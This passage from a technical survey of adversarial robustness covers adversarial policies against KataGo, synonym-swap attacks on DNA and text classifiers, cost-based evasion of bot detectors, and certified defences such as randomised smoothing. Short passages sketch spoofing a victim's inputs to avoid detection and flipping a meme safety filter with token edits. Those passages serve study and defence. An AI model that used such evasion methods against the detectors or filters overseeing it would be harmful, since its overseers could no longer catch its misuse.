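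This budget allows a guarantee. One can pair the adversary's moves with a normal opponent's so that they differ on any given turn with probability at most β. Over T turns, the chance that the two games ever diverge is at most 1 − (1 − β)ᵀ. If a normal opponent wins a share w₀ of games, the adversary therefore wins at most

w₀ + 1 − (1 − β)ᵀ.

Suppose normal amateurs practically never beat KataGo and the opponent has 149 turns. With β = 0.001, no adversary can win more than about 14% of its games. The limit rises to 78% with β = 0.01 and exceeds 99.9% with β = 0.05. These limits can be calculated without knowing how KataGo works, but they are useful only for adversaries that rarely do anything unusual. The cyclic adversary's early moves near the edges would alone exceed a budget that small.

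*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) presents a more general formulation of adversarial policies and a provable defence. If a defence relies on a behaviour budget, its proof covers only opponents within that budget. Setting the budget also requires deciding what counts as normal play. A move near the edge may be common among beginners and very rare among professionals, so the same adversary can be within a budget based on beginners' play but far outside one based on professionals' play.

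### Detecting an attack

A detectability budget looks at whole games instead of single moves. Let P be the distribution of game records when the adversary plays, and P₀ the distribution when normal opponents play. The total variation distance is

D = ½ · Σ |P(g) − P₀(g)|,

summed over all possible games g. If half the games come from the adversary, the best possible detector identifies the source correctly with probability ½ + ½D. The budget is an upper limit on D.

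D also limits the attacker's gain, since w − w₀ ≤ D. An adversary whose games are indistinguishable from those of normal opponents can't win more often than they do. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, when normal opponents almost never win, must have a D of at least about 0.973. A detector can then be right about 98.7% of the time by reporting an attack whenever KataGo loses.

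Noticing the defeat afterwards doesn't prevent it, but some adversaries can be detected earlier. Suppose that one opponent in 1,000 is the adversary that opens by passing, and that normal players pass on their first move in one game out of 10,000. After a first-move pass, the probability of an attack is about 91%. Other cyclic adversaries start less conspicuously, and a detector would need a good model of ordinary play to recognise them in time. Unusual play alone doesn't prove an attack, since a beginner may also pass at a strange moment.

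The limit on the attacker's gain applies because the detector receives the real game, so an attacker who controls the program's inputs can avoid it. For example, the attacker could show KataGo an ordinary game against an invented opponent and copy KataGo's replies onto the board of the real game. As long as each reply was legal on both boards, KataGo's inputs would look normal while it lost the real game. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) studies attacks on programs that make a series of decisions, and describes its own attacks as "undetectable even for large budgets".

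### Which measures give a guarantee

The measures differ in what one can compute for a full-sized board and in whether a failed attack reveals anything about the program.

| Measure | What one can compute | Depends on the attacker's skill | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | A lower bound from each attack | Yes | Only by covering every possible opponent |
| Human robustness | Examples of failure, with human judges | Yes | None in practice |
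| Training compute | An upper bound from each attack | Yes | None, since a cheaper attack may exist |
| Inference compute | The trend against a known adversary | Yes | None for unknown adversaries |
| Turns tampered with | An exact count | The damage does, the count doesn't | Only with a further limit on each edit |
| Behaviour | The departure from a chosen model of normal play | The limit on wins doesn't | Yes, for very small β |
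| Detectability | An estimate from game records | The limit on wins doesn't | Yes, if the program sees the real game |

Proofs that cover limited edits exist for some other discrete inputs and could make a tampering budget more useful. The guarantees for behaviour and detectability, by contrast, come entirely from restricting the opponent. For the same β and number of turns, the limit on how much the adversary can gain over a normal opponent is the same whether the victim is KataGo or a program that moves at random.

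## Other discrete inputs: allowed changes and proofs of robustness

Like Go positions, words, DNA and logical formulas can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Anyone attacking a program that takes them as input must decide which edits to allow, how to check that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and how to search for one that makes the program answer wrongly. Lan and colleagues made these choices for Go, and researchers in other fields have made different ones.

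| Input | Permitted edit | Reason to think the answer stays the same | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go position | Add one or two stones | A stronger program gives nearly the same winning chance | Try all candidates after a cheap filter |
| Text | Replace words with synonyms | Automatic measures of meaning and style | Change one word at a time and keep the best versions |
| Program file | Insert, delete or replace bytes | The attacker picks edits that leave the program working | Repeated local edits |
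| Graph | Add or remove a few edges | Usually an assumption | Follow a gradient over fractions of an edge, then draw whole edits |
| DNA | Replace a codon with a synonymous one | The genetic code gives the same protein | As for text |
| Logical formula | Add or remove terms under fixed rules | A proof | As for graph edges |
| Social-media account | Change its age or activity, at a price | A bot is still a bot | Find the cheapest path |

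The third column matters most, because it determines whether a changed output counts as a mistake.

### Synonyms in text and DNA

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, keep the definition used for images but replace the limit ε on distance with

d(x, x′) ≤ γ,

where d measures the difference in meaning. For text, d has two parts. One compares the average embeddings of the two texts, using embeddings in which synonyms lie close together. The other uses a language model to check that the new text is about as probable as the old one.

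DNA allows an exact check of whether a change alters the encoded protein. DNA is written in four letters, and a cell reads a gene in groups of three letters, called codons. Codons stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and most amino acids have several codons. GAA and GAG, for example, both stand for glutamic acid, so swapping them changes the DNA but not the protein. Kuleshov and colleagues set d to 0 if two sequences encode the same protein and to infinity otherwise, with γ = 0.

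The attack uses a beam search. It tries every permitted change to one symbol, keeps the few versions that most favour the wrong class, and repeats the process from those. It stops when the classifier is wrong with enough confidence, or when it has changed too large a share of the symbols.

The DNA classifiers had to distinguish real pieces of mouse genes from copies with half of the letters changed at random.

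| Classifier | Accuracy on untouched genes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time) | 94.6% | 8.9% |
| Convolutional network | 90.8% | 8.0% |
| Naive Bayes (adds up the evidence from each symbol separately) | 88.5% | 8.7% |

Guessing between two classes would give about 50% accuracy, so the attack reversed nearly all the correct answers. It changed 9% to 10% of the letters for the two networks and about 5% for naive Bayes.

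Text classifiers also did badly under attack. An LSTM's accuracy on restaurant and business reviews fell from 94.7% to 33.2% when the attack replaced about one word in ten, while random changes left it at 94.5%. A second comparison in the paper gives 5.9% for what appears to be the same classifier, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The check is also looser for text. In one spam message, the attack replaced "application" with "petition" and "accepted" with "recognized", and the classifier's output went from 100% spam to 89% not spam. The replacements change the meaning, but the message is still spam, and people hired to label the texts did about equally well on the original and altered versions.

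For graphs, Kuleshov and colleagues changed only the order in which the nodes were listed. This doesn't change the graph, much as rotating a Go board doesn't change the game. On one set of protein graphs, accuracy still fell from 65.4% to 30.1%. The attack can only work on a network whose output depends on the node order, so using a network without this dependence prevents it.

Attacks that alter the graph itself go back at least to work by Zügner and colleagues in 2018. A common limit is the number of edges an attacker may add or remove. In a graph with 35 nodes, there are 595 ways to change one edge and 176,715 ways to change two, not far below the 722 and 259,920 ways to change one and two points on a Go board. As in Go, this limit doesn't measure how much a change matters. Losing one friend seldom changes what kind of user someone is on a social network, but removing one bond can turn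 a molecule into a different substance.

### Chance correlations

Kuleshov and colleagues attribute the success of synonym swaps partly to coincidence. In a large vocabulary, some words that carry no information will by chance appear more often in one class of the training data. If "definitely" is more common in positive reviews and "certainly" isn't, replacing "certainly" with "definitely" pushes the classifier towards "positive" without changing the meaning.

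They estimate how many such words to expect. Suppose that V words carry no information, each makes up a share p of the text, and the training data contain D words. The expected number of words that seem to favour a given class by more than γ, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, is at least

V · [1 − Φ(γ/σ)], where σ² = (1/D) · (1/p − 1)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With V = 5,000, p = 1/10,000 and a million words of training data, σ is about 0.1. At γ = 0.2, which means that a word looks at least 22% more common in one class, the formula gives about 114 misleading words.

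The same formula gives practically none for DNA. Each of the 64 codons has a share of roughly 1/64, so with a million codons σ is about 0.008, and a γ of 0.2 is 25 standard deviations away. Yet the attack worked even better on DNA than on text, so coincidence can't be the main cause for DNA.

Kuleshov and colleagues also mention that synonyms may really differ in frequency between the two classes. This seems more likely for DNA, because mice use some synonymous codons more often than others and random changes weaken that preference. The classifier would then have learned a real pattern that the attacker can remove without changing the protein.

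Go has only three symbols, so chance correlations of single stones can't explain much there either. The habit of looking near the last move, which Lan and colleagues exploited, is more like the codon preference because it is a real regularity of ordinary games that an attacker can break.

Kuleshov and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the network on slightly shifted embeddings, which correspond to no actual DNA. The LSTM's accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%, with no loss on unaltered genes. Training on such embeddings can therefore help against edits to actual sequences, although the classifier still got about two-thirds of the attacked genes wrong.

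### Formulas with a known answer

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attack networks that solve logical and mathematical puzzles. One puzzle is whether a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (a or c)

is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Here a = true, b = false, c = true works. Each bracket is a clause, and the items inside it are literals. No known method decides this quickly for every large formula, so an attacker who edits a formula can't simply solve the new one. Geisler and colleagues allow only edits whose effect they can prove:

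- If the formula is satisfiable and the attacker knows a solution, the attacker may add or remove any literals as long as every clause keeps one that the solution makes true. The second clause above could become (b or c), since c is true.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may remove literals as long as no clause becomes empty. This leaves fewer ways to satisfy each clause.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may also add or change clauses, as long as some of the remaining clauses already contradict each other.

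These edits need no limit on their size, because even a very large one keeps the right answer.

Their second puzzle is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Here the right answer changes, but in a known way. Inserting a new town Z between towns A and B lengthens a trip by

w(A, Z) + w(Z, B) − w(A, B),

where w is the distance between two towns. Suppose this detour is smallest for P and Q, which are neighbours on the old best route. Any new trip passes through Z between some pair A and B. Without Z, it is a trip through the old towns and can't be shorter than the old best route. The new trip is therefore at least as long as the old best route plus the smallest detour, and inserting Z between P and Q achieves exactly that length.

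For example, the best route around four towns at the corners of a 10-kilometre square is 40 km long. A fifth town 1 km outside the middle of one side adds about 0.2 km if the route visits it between the two nearest corners, and at least 3 km if the route visits it between any other two corners. The new best route is therefore about 40.2 km.

This satisfies the exact definition of robust error without a judge, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Geisler and colleagues nevertheless found that small edits easily fooled the neural solvers they tested.

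Some added stones in Go could pass a similar test. Suppose a black group is safe even if Black never answers an attack on it. If a black stone fills a point of the group's territory and the group is still safe in this way, area scoring gives Black the same points as before. An algorithm can check this kind of safety, so confirming that the stone is meaningless, apart from rare effects on repetition bans, would not require a stronger program. But such stones are probably a small part of those that Lan and colleagues tried.

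### The attacker's cost

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) measures robustness by the attacker's cost instead of by distance. It uses a graph in which each node is a version of the input and each arrow is an edit with a cost. The minimal adversarial cost is the total cost of the lowest-cost path from the original input to a version that fools the classifier.

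Suppose a detector flags an account as a bot when 3m + r < 12, where m is the account's age in months and r is the number of batches of replies it has posted. The attacker starts with m = 0 and r = 0. Each month of age adds $5 to the price of an account, and each batch of replies costs $1. The attacker can evade the detector with four months of age, the fewest changes possible, for $20, or with twelve batches of replies for $12. A limit on the number of changes can therefore allow the $20 attack and exclude the $12 attack, which an attacker who cares about money would prefer.

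Kulynych and colleagues find the cheapest path with A*, a standard search method. For each version of the input, A* adds the money already spent to a lower bound on the remaining cost, and always continues from the version with the smallest total. In the example, a dollar buys at most one point towards the 12, so the number of points still missing is the lower bound in dollars.

| Version | Spent | Points still missing | Total |
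|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | 12 | 12 |
| One batch of replies | $1 | 11 | 12 |
| One month of age | $5 | 9 | 14 |

A* follows the replies, whose total stays at 12, and finds the cheapest attack without exploring older accounts further. No attack can be cheaper, because the bound never overestimates.

Kulynych and colleagues obtain such bounds by letting the features take fractional values. The smallest successful attack with fractions is never larger than the smallest one without them, so a robustness bound for the ordinary ε-ball also holds for discrete inputs. The bound is easy to compute for a linear detector like the one above. The same approach would be valid for a Go network, but a tiny fraction of a stone may be enough to fool the network, and the bound would then be close to zero.

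They motivate A* with a worst case of 4³⁰ nodes, which would take 36 years to search at a nanosecond per node. This figure counts sequences of edits, many of which lead to the same account. Two features that can each move 30 steps up or down give only 3,721 different accounts, and a search that recognises repeats would finish at once. But ten such features give about 7 × 10¹⁷ accounts, so the bound becomes useful.

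The guarantee also depends on the graph including every edit the attacker can make, because a missing edit could allow an attack that costs less than the proven minimum. Any successful attack still gives a valid upper limit on the minimum cost, such as the compute used to train an attack that beats KataGo.

### Checking every board

The simplest way to prove robustness is to test every allowed change. If a Go state has 150 empty points, there are 150 × 149 = 22,350 ways to add one black and one white stone, or fewer if some of the resulting boards are illegal. A network without search needs one evaluation per board. With search at 800 visits per board, the total is about 18 million evaluations. If the program answers correctly on every board, no attack of this kind exists for that state.

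Someone still has to know the right answer on all 22,350 boards. The program must also give the same answer each time it is run on the same board. A search that runs several threads at once may not, and then a single run proves little. The result covers only one state with one move history. The number of boards also grows quickly, to over 121 million with two added stones of each colour.

### Hiding most of the input

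For larger sets, one can prove something about all the changed inputs without trying them. Randomised smoothing does this by running a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and taking a vote. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, adapt it to attackers who may change a limited number of pixels. Their noise consists of hiding most of the picture. Applied to a Go board, the method would work like this:

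1. Choose 20 of the 361 points at random and hide the others. "Hidden" needs its own symbol, so that the network doesn't confuse a hidden point with an empty one.
2. Let a network trained on such boards answer from the 20 visible points.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker changes two points. If a draw includes neither of them, the network receives the same input as on the original board, so its vote stays the same. The probability that a draw misses both is (341 × 340) / (361 × 360) = 89.2%, so at most 10.8% of the votes can change. If the winning answer has more than 60.8% of the votes on the original board, it keeps more than half after any change to two points.

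In general, with d points, k of them visible and ρ changed, the share of votes that can change is at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

| Visible points | Changed points | Votes that can change | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 5.5% | 55.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 10.8% | 60.8% |
| 20 | 11 | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 47.8% | 97.8% |

Showing the network more points helps it answer correctly but makes each changed point more likely to be shown. Even a unanimous vote can't prove robustness to 12 changes when 20 points are visible, or to a single change when more than 180 are visible.

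Levine and Feizi estimate the votes from a sample because there are too many possible draws to count them all. They use 1,000 draws to find the leading answer and 10,000 more to compute a lower bound on its share of the votes. The resulting guarantee, called a certificate, holds with 95% confidence. The proof works for any network, since it uses only the fact that identical inputs get identical votes.

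On MNIST digits, showing the classifier 45 of the 784 pixels gave the best results. It classified 96.7% of the digits correctly, and for more than half of all digits the correct answer was guaranteed against any change to eight pixels. The best attack tested had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with nine for an ordinary network. The method reduces accuracy more on harder pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from about 76% to 61% at the setting with the largest guarantee, 16 pixels.

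### Insertions, symmetries and mixed inputs

Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts all the others, so the Hamming distance between the two versions can be very large. Edit distance avoids this by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) prove robustness to all three for a classifier that deletes symbols at random before each vote.

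Suppose the method deletes each symbol with 99% probability. A replaced symbol can affect a vote only if it survives, which happens 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of r replaced symbols survives is therefore 1 − 0.99ʳ. If the leading answer has 95% of the votes, it can lose up to 45 percentage points before it falls to half, so the guarantee covers 59 edits. For insertions and deletions, Huang and colleagues compare both sequences with the longest sequence of symbols they share. If the method deletes every symbol outside this shared part, both sequences give the same result.

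On a well-known malware detector, the method was correct and provably robust to 128 edits for 91% of the files. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds 129 bytes. The method needed about 1,000 runs of the detector, while checking every possible edit would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. With an ordinary majority vote, a guarantee of this size requires deleting more than 99.4% of the bytes. The detector must therefore recognise malware from about half a percent of each file, which is possible only if the evidence is spread throughout the file.

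Symmetry can extend a certificate at no extra cost. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, measure distance after lining up the two inputs as well as possible:

d̂(x, x′) = min d(x, g·x′),

where the minimum is over all symmetries g. If someone rotates a Go board and adds a stone, hundreds of points may differ, but the new distance is 1. Their definition of robustness also turns the output back before comparing it, as any fair test of moves on a rotated board must.

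Schuchardt and colleagues prove that if the network respects the symmetries, an ordinary certificate also covers all the rotated and reflected versions. A vote over random sets of points preserves this property, since every set of 20 points is equally likely before and after a rotation. A certificate for up to two changed points covers 260,643 boards including the original, and symmetry raises this to as many as 2,085,144. The same argument turns a certificate for changed edges into one that holds for any numbering of the graph's nodes. They also allow different weights for adding and removing an edge, much as a cost-based attack weights its changes.

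Some inputs combine symbols with continuous numbers, as a Go state does with its stones and komi. Proving robustness to each kind of change separately does not prove robustness to both together. Suppose Black leads by 9 points on the board and komi is 7.5, so Black wins by 1.5. Black still wins if komi rises to 8.5 or if an edit to the stones reduces the lead on the board to 8, but White wins if both happen.

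Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate for numerical and symbolic inputs. They add random noise to the numbers and randomly replace symbols, then calculate the worst effect of changing both at once. In a test on census records, they could guarantee some correct answers for numerical changes of up to 1.9 if categories such as occupation stayed fixed, but none beyond 0.75 if two categories could also change.

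Delattre and colleagues also tested a safety filter on memes whose picture and text are harmless separately but offensive together. When the attacker could only append words to the text, the joint certificate covered about three added tokens (words or parts of words) on average. When the attacker could replace any token, the average fell to 0.33. They attribute this to the prompts, because changing one or two tokens often switches the filter's decision between safe and unsafe. If so, the guarantees shrink when a small change can switch the decision, as it can in Go.

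### A proof of the wrong answer

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the usual kind of certificate, which guarantees that the model's answer stays the same under the allowed changes. This guarantee suits malware detection, because a few changed bytes seldom make a malicious program harmless, and a false alarm about a program that the edits have broken does little damage. In Go, as with the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited, the guarantee is inappropriate whenever a change alters the correct answer.

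In the earlier ladder example, suppose a program uses votes, each based on 20 visible points, to decide whether Black's move at C4 captures the white stone, and 90% of the votes are yes. This answer is correct when there is no white stone at Q16. Adding that stone changes one point, so it can change at most 5.5% of the votes. At least 84.5% are still yes, but that answer is now wrong. The certificate guarantees this mistake, and better training can't prevent it as long as the program starts with such a large majority.

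The draws contain too little information. Both C3 and Q16 are visible in only 0.3% of them. MNIST digits are still readable with a similar share of pixels visible, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat the same information. In Go, 20 points can't show whether a group has two eyes or how many liberties a long chain has. A program also can't determine which moves are legal on such a board, so it can't search ahead.

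A certificate would make more sense if it covered only edits that don't change the correct answer. One could, for instance, hide points only inside provably safe territory. The method would then have to identify the same territory before and after each edit, and the certificate would not cover changes in contested areas, where games are decided.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. If each vote came from a program that uses 800 visits on a full board, the 11,000 draws of Levine and Feizi would take 8.8 million network evaluations per state. For ordinary classifiers, Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by running the full method only on a sample of typical inputs and using the results to calibrate a quick test. On ImageNet, the quick test ran the network once per picture instead of 1,950 times, and it approved 56% of the pictures, compared with 70% for the full method.

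The saving comes from a weaker guarantee, which allows the quick test to wrongly approve up to 5% of inputs on average. This limit holds only if the original inputs, before any tampering, are drawn in the same way as the calibration sample. An opponent in Go chooses half the moves and can steer the game towards states that the sample doesn't represent.
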